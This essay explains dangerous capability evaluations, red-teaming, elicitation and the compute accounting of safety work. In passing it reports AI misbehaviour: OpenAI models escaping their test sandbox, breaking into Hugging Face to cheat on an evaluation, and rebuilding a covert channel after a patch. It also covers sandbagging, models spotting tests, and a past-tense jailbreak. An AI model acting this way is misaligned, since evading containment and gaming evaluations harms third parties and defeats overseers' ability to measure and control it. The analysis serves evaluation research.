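# Dangerous capability evaluations and red-teaming: safety spending or capability elicitation?

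## What dangerous capability evaluations and red-teaming are

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, usually do both before a release, and they usually call the work safety. How much of it should count as safety spending is open to dispute. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to get the best attack they can from it, and the result may lead to a safeguard, a better product, good publicity or no change.

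The totals at stake are small. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week of July 2026 went to safety work. If, for illustration, tests for dangerous capabilities made up two of those six percentage points, counting them as capability work instead would cut the safety share by a third, even though the research itself had not changed.

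### Can it, would it, and do the safeguards hold?

Shevlane and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the practice in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They defined "dangerous capability evaluations" as tests of what a model can do, and "alignment evaluations" as tests of its propensity to use those abilities for harm. They argued that developers needed both to make responsible decisions about training, deployment and security. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues turned the proposal into working tests covering cyber skills, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) and self-reasoning, according to the survey of the field in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

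A model's ability to cause harm is distinct from its propensity to do so. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model that helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned, and that a model can disobey its instructions without being able to do much damage. Musheno's example of the two dangers combined is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had meant to test its models' ability to do such things, but the evaluation also revealed their propensity to do them.

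Red-teamers mostly work on a separate question, whether the safeguards hold. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They measured what each model disclosed about hazardous subjects when asked directly, how well it resisted a program that kept pressing it over many turns, and how usable its answers were once it gave in. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant ones did not give less usable answers when they gave in. The correlations between the three measures were weak to moderate, from about 0.33 to 0.56, so a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its scores on the others. Testing only knowledge therefore overstates the risk from a model that reliably refuses to share what it knows, and testing only refusals understates the risk when the few answers a model does give are usable.

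For this reason, testers often examine the same model twice. Pre-mitigation testing measures what the model can do before the developer adds safeguards. Post-mitigation testing measures how much of that ability an attacker can still reach once they are in place. The distinction also matters for how the spending is classified, because a red team that defeats a safeguard has found something for the developer to repair, whereas a test of raw ability initially shows only how good the model is.

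### What should follow from a result

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. The action, called a mitigation, can be a safeguard, restricted access, stronger security, a delay or a cancelled release. Developers publish frontier safety policies that set out in advance which dangers they test for and which results should lead to which mitigations. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined them later, but by December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California law now requires large developers to publish such a policy and to say how they assess their models against its thresholds, so they would have to pay for some of the testing even if they cared little about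 safety.

Nine of the twelve policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat by itself once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises safeguards before deployment for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

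These policies therefore depend on tests that measure how capable a model really is. Such tests require elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get the model's best performance on a task. METR finds an intention to elicit full capability in seven of the twelve policies. Magic's and xAI's policies set thresholds but include no such intention. This omission is strange because a developer could keep almost any model's results below a threshold by testing it half-heartedly.

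### One biology evaluation from start to finish

Jin and colleagues at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications built FUSE, which is a useful guide to the middle of the process. They designed it to compare models, so the human baseline and the threshold in the account below come from other work.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what they already have and where an AI model could help them. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker with general scientific literacy but no training in the field, who can query a commercial model repeatedly and has no laboratory. The choice of attacker matters because an explanation that greatly helps a novice may be useless to a state weapons programme, which already employs people who know it. CSIS recommends that evaluators write down the harmful outcome, the resources the actor already has, the bottleneck the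 model removes, the physical obstacles that remain, and whether the same ability would help defenders. Writing a threat model takes time from the developer's staff and from outside experts in biology or security, but practically no compute.

Experts and staff then build the tasks. FUSE has one set each of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, scenarios for long adversarial conversations, and open-ended requests for dangerous content. The writers must know the subject well enough to tell a dangerous detail from a harmless one, and engineers must build software that gives the tasks to a model and records its responses. Engineering is a larger share of the work in a cyber evaluation, because engineers must also set up machines for the model to attack.

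A score means little without a human baseline, which measures how people do on the same task. Researchers may test experts, or they may give some participants the model and others only the internet. In one study of the second kind that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a little over half of the model group did.) Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself. These results can both be true, because carrying out a protocol by hand takes different skills from writing one. The laboratory result also doesn't settle the matter for 2026, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and the models in it are now more than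 a year old. A human baseline requires participants, supervisors and, for laboratory work, a laboratory, but very little compute.

The next step is elicitation, in which engineers look for the prompts and tools that get the most out of the model. They may write a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. FUSE automates part of this work against the safeguards by having a second model play the attacker. The attacker escalates its requests and, in the chemistry and biology tests, adapts them to the replies. Elicitation takes skilled staff and a lot of compute, and it is the step most like ordinary product development.

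Once the test runs begin, compute is the main input. The team gives the model the finished tasks, often many times, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The runs also need containment, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests developers have provided too little of it. According to one timeline CSIS cites, OpenAI's models had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel.

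People or models then have to score the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark. For open-ended material, FUSE uses a small language model to sort the records and a larger one to grade them against a rubric, so scoring also uses compute. Experts have to check the automatic grader. Three experts who marked FUSE material by hand agreed closely with one another, with intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for resistance to attack and 0.85 for harm. The grader put the material in roughly the same order as the experts did, but on a 100-point scale its marks were 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

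This makes the next step, judging results against a threshold, difficult because a threshold is absolute. A developer who knows that one model is worse than another still has to decide whether either gives a novice "meaningful" help. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the ground that they leave room for judgement while the science is young, while xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. Both approaches take senior staff time, which compute figures do not include.

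Finally, staff write the report, usually as part of a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model and that includes its safety test results. They take some care over what to leave out. Jin and colleagues, for instance, keep their most sensitive prompts and answers under controlled access.

### What the results can show

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. They judge current evaluation methods unreliable for assessing both what models can do and how they tend to behave.

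Some of the errors make models look more able than they are. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often get right by a shortcut, and this inflates scores. The knowledge stage of FUSE has this format, and Jin and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound on what a model would recall unaided in an open-ended answer. Errors can also make models look less able. Experimenters have observed sandbagging, in which a model does worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

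Good benchmark scores can also hide bad behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Safeguards also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. For some models, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round the safety training.

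A positive result is therefore more conclusive than a negative one. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task, at least with the help it was given. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Because a failure is inconclusive, conscientious testers always have a reason to try harder to elicit dangerous abilities, so the most careful evaluations tend to look the most like capability research and the least like safety work.

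### Money, staff and compute

Safety effort has no standard unit. It can be measured in money, in staff or their hours, or in compute, meaning the chips a piece of work uses and for how long. The steps above use all three in very different proportions, so a test can be a large share of one total and a negligible share of another. The table shows where four common kinds of testing would appear.

| Work | Money | Staff | Compute |
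|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with human volunteers, run by a contractor | The whole fee | Only the employees who manage the contract | Almost nothing |
| Automated cyber runs on the developer's own chips | Often no line of its own | A few engineers | Most of the effort |
| In-house red team writing attacks by hand | Salaries, inside the general payroll | Every member | Very little |
| Unpaid outside tester | Nothing | Nothing | Only the queries |

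Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses compute to measure resources. Anthropic conceded that this measure is imperfect because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This is true of some steps in dangerous capability evaluation but not others. If a developer doubled its budget for biologists and baseline trials, its compute share would barely change. If it ran its automated cyber tests ten times as often, the share could rise noticeably even if the extra runs produced no new findings.

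The proportions of staff and compute are also shifting. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that would let outsiders see developers' progress in automating their own research. One is the capital share of AI research spending, roughly the share spent on machines rather than people. This share will rise in testing too. As AI agents take over writing tasks and grading answers, a developer's evaluation team will have fewer staff and use more compute to do the same amount of testing.

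Even if people agreed on a unit, they would still have to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen want AI companies to publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in capability research. They place evaluations under "internal inference", the running of models for the company's own purposes, along with coding agents and the trial runs that feed further training. They then divide internal inference into capability and safety. As a general rule, they count work as capability if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but for internal inference they refer to "significant" effects. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

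Anthropic's rule counted slightly more work as safety than Dean and Larsen's does. According to Soni, it counted compute as capability work when the compute advanced safety and capability equally, so work that mainly served safety presumably counted as safety. If a cyber evaluation were run mainly to decide on safeguards, but its scaffold also made the developer's coding product appreciably better, Anthropic would probably have called it safety, while Dean and Larsen would call it capability. Their stricter rule suits their purpose, because a company under pressure to slow down would have a strong incentive to disguise capability research as safety work. But if the rule were used to measure how much a developer does for safety, it would leave out some of the developer's most useful tests.

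## How eliciting a capability can also build it

Dangerous capability tests and commercial products both depend on getting a model's best performance, so one scaffold can serve both. When a model doesn't show a dangerous capability, the reason may only be that the testers didn't try hard enough. They therefore have to try at least as hard as the people they are worried about, and whatever they build to do this remains after the test.

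### When a low score means low risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses the conditions under which a poor result is reassuring. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The testers choose the measure, such as how many backdoors (hidden weaknesses) a model slips into a company's code each month. They build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicit the best performance they can on the proxy, and extrapolate from that to the real danger.

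People outside the company may get more out of the model than the testers did. To rule this out, the testers act as attackers. If they are at least as capable as the real attackers, their results are an upper bound on what those attackers could achieve. Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled, so the terrorists are unlikely to get further than the team did. But the team has to finish before the release, and attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

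Elicitation methods also improve after the test, so a model that failed a task in March can complete it in October with a better scaffold. Redwood Research argues that no red team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and proposes that developers forecast such improvements and re-run their tests as methods advance. Re-running tests only helps while the developer controls the model. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief has copied them, nobody can withdraw the model, even if a later test reveals that it has become dangerous.

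Before METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it had forecast that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves. It then checked whether the new model was such an incremental step and concluded that it was. METR (2024) also suggested a safety margin, so that a developer acts while its model is still somewhat below the dangerous level. Nobody knows how wide the margin should be. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wrote that researchers do not yet understand how later enhancements will affect performance, and asked applicants to work out which advances should prompt retesting of models already in use.

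The model may also sandbag, as described earlier. One remedy is to train it on some of the dangerous tasks, so that holding back lowers its reward, and then measure it on the rest. This can fail when there are few tasks. In Redwood's example, the testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for measurement. If the tasks about colluding with other AI systems all fell in the measured half, training would not correct a model that held back only on those. The testers would need more tasks and a more accurate training signal, which a developer also needs to make a model more capable.

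### What the methods gain

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts the methods for improving a trained model's capabilities into five kinds: prompting, tool use, scaffolding, "solution choice" (generating several answers and picking one) and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

In work from 2024, METR tested how much these methods add, using 195 moderately easy tasks such as repairing a server or building a simple website. GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training and 30% after it, a gain about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then improved the tools and prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. Together, these changes raised the figure to 38%, but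 the increase was not statistically significant. METR cautioned that it had limited access to the model and expected substantial room for improvement.

The size of the gain varies across more recent comparisons. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared plain test scaffolds with commercial ones by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and then in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before one goes ahead, and then in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Neither product gave a clear gain. When METR resampled its results many times to see how far they depended on chance, Claude Code beat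 ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR worried that it had given Claude Code too little text to work with, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), but the result barely changed.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a small gain in pass rates from switching scaffolds. Researchers ran two models on the same tasks in several coding scaffolds, including Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode. For a given model, the pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two evaluation teams could therefore reach much the same finding using very different amounts of compute.

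The largest gains come from public leaderboards. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares 36 pairs of results, each with one score from a scaffold made for the benchmark and one from a generic scaffold. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 34 pairs, mostly by 20 to 50 points. The analysis has no named author, and leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The generic scaffold may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined a generalist scaffold from the same family of leaderboards and note that it requires the model to write Python code for every action, even to search the internet. They offer their comparison only as tentative evidence that specialist scaffolds can beat that particular scaffold.

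These results are compatible if a poor scaffold hides a lot of ability and a decent one hides little. METR found something similar in 2024, when two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own simplest agent running the same model. If this is right, testers need a decent scaffold to avoid badly underestimating the danger, but improving it further will seldom reveal much more. Most of the evidence comes from software and general office tasks, though, and weapons work may be different. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, predicts from results on other safety properties that multiple-choice formats and scaffolds that lose information will also distort measurements of dangerous biological and cyber abilities. He calls testing this the most urgent extension of the work.

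### Where the by-products go

After a test, the team still has the scaffold, the tasks and their graders, and notes on where the model failed. All of these could help build a more capable model, though the evidence that anyone has used them this way is weaker than the argument that someone could.

The documented cases of scaffold reuse go from products to tests. METR made minor changes to Claude Code and Codex and used them as test scaffolds. The reverse is plausible, especially inside a developer where the same engineers may work on both, but a good test scaffold wouldn't necessarily be a good product. METR's tests run without human input, while people mostly use coding products interactively and check the work as it goes. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex with no user present, the model sometimes finished by offering to do more work for the user.

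The evidence is clearer that the same people work on tests and products. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that Open Philanthropy had paid professors who develop AI agents to build benchmarks for them. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source software agent. A scaffold built for the benchmark could easily have been reused in the product, but defun does not show that this happened. Max Nadeau, who presented the funding call for Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that grantees would put some effort into building capable agents to test, but he expected most of their effort to go into the measurement.

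A task with an automatic grader needs little adaptation to become a training environment, whatever its author built it for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks with finely graded scores where possible, and for tasks that give the model feedback as it works. Both features make a test more informative and would also be useful in training. How likely a developer is to train on such a task depends on the capability it tests. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to train their models on AI research and development, which Open Philanthropy put first on its list of abilities to test, but much less reason to train them to plan a biological attack.

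Proof that developers have trained on hazard tests is harder to find. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which its o3 model scored 25% when earlier models had scored under 2%. But access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, o3 also used much more compute to answer, and FrontierMath tests mathematics, not a hazard. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a case in which reusing tests served safety instead. METR gave agents a second task to pursue alongside each task in HCAST, its existing suite of capability tasks, and measured how well another model, acting as a monitor, could notice that the agent was doing something else.

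Failure analyses are the easiest by-product to reuse, because anyone can read them. In METR's 2026 comparison, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In another task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them through an automated script and did not print the results. An engineer at Anthropic could use either observation to decide what to fix, although METR reports no case of this. Developers do draw such lessons from their own experiments. After Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop, Anthropic attributed many of the model's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding and recommended more careful prompts and better business tools (quoted in the discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*).

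### Whether evaluators speed up capabilities

That essay attacks the whole approach. Its author argues that companies move on to new models before they have explored the current ones, which leaves an "overhang" of undiscovered abilities. A model may therefore be well past a red line by the time a test shows it reaching the line. The author admits that looking for these abilities is itself capability research, since a technique that gets more out of a weak model will often work on a stronger one. In the discussion, a critic of METR argued that evaluators either miss the relevant abilities and create unwarranted confidence, or are doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work".

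Defenders of METR replied that evaluators add too little to matter. One wrote that OpenAI's further training "dwarfed" METR's efforts, and that a minimal scaffold with a single tool got Claude Opus 4 to 67% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, compared with 74% for a stronger set-up. Another said that METR had worked hard to raise scores on its own benchmark and had beaten many commercial scaffolds of the time, but had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their training.

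This is a good answer for outside evaluators, and METR's measurements support it. It is a weaker answer for a developer's own evaluation team, which can have full access to the model and pass on what it learns to the people who train the next one. It also does not remove the worry about false confidence, because methods too basic to advance the field may also be too basic to find dangerous capabilities.

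How serious that worry is depends on the ability. On software tasks, METR's simple scaffolds roughly keep up with commercial products, so a competent tester probably isn't missing much that today's users could find. Testers may be missing more in biology. One participant in the discussion thought reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily reached abilities since GPT-4, but still found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation would get much more help with bioweapons out of a model. METR gave a reason to expect this in 2024, when it warned that there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks than on those OpenAI had already optimised for. If so, extra elicitation is most useful for safety in areas that product teams have neglected, where it is also least likely to improve a product. Cyber and AI research tests are the hard cases because developers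 want those abilities anyway.

METR has faced this trade-off since 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and belonged to Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. At the team's request, Christiano set out his view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted evaluators to publish tasks, results, accounts of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. The drawbacks he expected were that people who had underestimated the models might invest more in them, and that researchers might make faster progress if they understood the models' limits. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than these drawbacks, because the people pushing hardest for progress already understood the models well, while policymakers and the public did not.

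Christiano also thought that slower progress later would partly offset faster progress on agents now. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would use up easy improvements and so slow it by about half a day later. A day later would be worth at least two days now, because there would be more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying attention. On those figures, the later slowdown makes up for the acceleration (0.5 × 2 = 1), and any benefit from better understanding is a net gain. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0.1, each day of acceleration would lose 0.8 of a day on balance, and the case for accelerating would depend entirely on the value of the information gained.

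Christiano also argued that agents built from human-readable steps are an unusually safe kind of AI. One respondent to his essay agreed that sharing was still good overall, but expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning, without such steps. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so this part of the case looks weaker now than in 2023.

Christiano said the ARC Evals team broadly sympathized with his position but wanted a wider discussion, and at the time the team was more cautious in practice than he advised. When it published its work on GPT-4 and Claude, it left out the transcripts, the details of its agents and any detailed discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. METR has since moved in his direction. In 2024 it described four versions of its agent and linked to the code for the two simplest, and in 2026 it published the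 failures of named products. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models METR tests, also helped with the 2024 work. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical support, and Anthropic collaborated on early fine-tuning experiments.

Before Open Philanthropy launched two calls for research on model capabilities in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who ran them, surveyed 47 senior people working to reduce the risks of AI. She told them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed the harm, and she asked them to ignore what else the money could buy. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports that 30 people answered. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their answers are therefore good evidence that the field did not want to stop such work, but they don't measure how much it speeds up AI development.

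In the comments, Jonathan Uesato was more confident about dangerous capability evaluations than about general capability measurement, because the former focus more on safety and are less directly tied to advancing capabilities. Oliver Habryka was happy with fine-tuning runs under about $1 million, but thought a $5 million run to train frontier models on many game environments would be bad. Nate Soares had no idea whether the calls would do good. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he did not think anyone had a workable plan for responding when dangerous abilities appeared.

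Developers can keep some of the benefit of sharing, with less risk, by sharing what they find while being more careful with their elicitation methods. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compiles research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, some from competing developers. It lists part of dangerous capability assessment as an area of mutual interest. A company or country that finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to tell its rivals, so that they can reduce the risk too. But methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share".

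This works better as a rule for publication than as a way to divide the work. Song and colleagues call for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities, because current tests cannot rule them out. Outsiders also need to know how hard the testers tried before they can judge a low score, so a report that leaves out the method is less useful. And if a developer publishes the finding but keeps the scaffold secret, its own product teams can still use the scaffold.

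## How published results advertise the model

A high score on a cyber or autonomy test shows regulators that a model could do damage, but it also helps the company by showing customers and investors that the model is good. A bank's security team, for example, may want a model that can break into networks so that it can test its own. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing. That result is alarming because an attacker could use the model the same way, but it is also an excellent product demonstration for customers who want to secure their own software.

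### A network attack in 32 steps

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, had early access to it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker takes over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

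The institute concluded from this only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had told it to attack. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. However, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and the model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

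In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude that going from three successes to six means ability has doubled. If both checkpoints had a success rate near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

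The trade press kept more of the caveats than one might expect. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* states the main limitation in its headline and mentions the absence of defenders in its summary. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* includes both capabilities and limits in its headline. Other coverage was less careful. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in the institute's April post. In May, The Decoder correctly reported that the newer checkpoint had cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, of which there were only two.

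Some readers used the same result against Anthropic. DIGIT reported that Mythos Preview "fell short of the AI‑doomsday scenario Anthropic initially implied". Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the security firm Airbus Protect, cited the institute's evaluation while advising security architects to "look past the marketing". The institute's independent evaluation therefore served as an endorsement of the model's strength and also gave sceptics a reason to discount the more frightening claims. Anthropic could benefit from the result without repeating it, because a government body had published it and journalists had passed it on.

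### Sixteen hours, half the time

The company itself relayed METR's time horizons, and it preserved their caveats less well. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, though it is easily misread as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a human expert.

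One of the original study's main authors had already complained about such misreadings in a January post for METR (2026). The horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

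Anthropic used METR's estimates in its June essay as evidence that AI is speeding up. The table compares METR's caveats with the essay.

| METR's caveat | Anthropic's essay |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds half the time | In a footnote. The main text refers to tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own" |
| The horizon measures difficulty, not working time | Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours |
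| The 95% interval is 8.5 to 55 hours | Absent |
| Tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity | "Software tasks" once, then simply "tasks" |
| Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable | Partly kept: the model is at the upper end of what METR can measure |

"Reliably" is the worst of these, because GPT-5 was not reliable on tasks near its horizon. Its horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

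Anthropic adds in the footnote that the trend looks the same at 80% success. This is true, but it is weaker support than it seems. METR fits each model's results with a logistic curve that has only two parameters, a midpoint and a steepness. If h50 and h80 are the horizons at 50% and 80% success and β is the steepness, then ln h80 = ln h50 − (ln 4)/β. As long as β is similar across models, h80 is a fixed fraction of h50, and the two horizons must double at the same rate. The January post for METR likewise warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The 80% horizon is also much shorter, which a customer would need to know when deciding what to delegate.

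The essay's forecast is better supported than its wording. Anthropic expects that, if the current doubling time of four months holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The forecast holds even at the older doubling time of seven months, which would raise the task length from 12 hours in March 2026 to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, by December 2027. But these would still be well-specified, mostly technical tasks, and the model would fail half the time.

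Not all of the essay is promotional. Anthropic calls its own figure for the growth in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and it argues that the world should have the option of slowing AI development down. It was more careful with its own numbers than with METR's. But the essay's subject has commercial value. Its timeline of AI development ends with a stage called "closing the loop", in which AI systems build their successors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the same idea was the core of the business plan in Anthropic's share prospectus by October. Anthropic was then basing its case for future growth on a trend it had presented in June as a reason to prepare for a pause.

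Other people simplified METR's chart long before Anthropic did. The journalist Derek Thompson suggests that when a measure becomes a meme, it becomes more popular but less precise.

### The charge that danger sells

Critics of the industry argue that danger claims, including those in system cards, are marketing. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and customers who would distrust an ordinary boast may believe an admission of danger. If the company then restricts access, it also looks responsible and makes the product exclusive.

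The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave this charge some support in May 2026, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He criticized people who panicked at METR's result for Mythos Preview, objecting that 50% success is a low bar, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that some of the recent progress probably came from tools around the models rather than the models themselves. He also mocked a forecast, then circulating, that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030, comparing it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling until it leaves for college. But he called Mythos Preview "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" and did not accuse METR or Anthropic of exaggerating in order to sell.

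Marcus is right that a chart based on a 50% success rate cannot show reliability, but Mythos Preview was reliable on some narrow tasks. The AI Security Institute reports that the model completed all six of the institute's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. Each task would take an expert at least eight hours. These self-contained puzzles are very different from a defended company network or a software engineer's whole job, but the results make it hard to dismiss the danger as hype.

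Defenders of publication can reply that silence would be worse. If Anthropic and the institute had withheld the range results, companies with badly maintained networks would have had one less reason to fix them, and attackers would hardly have been hindered. In its April post, the institute urged basic precautions such as regular security updates, access controls and logging.

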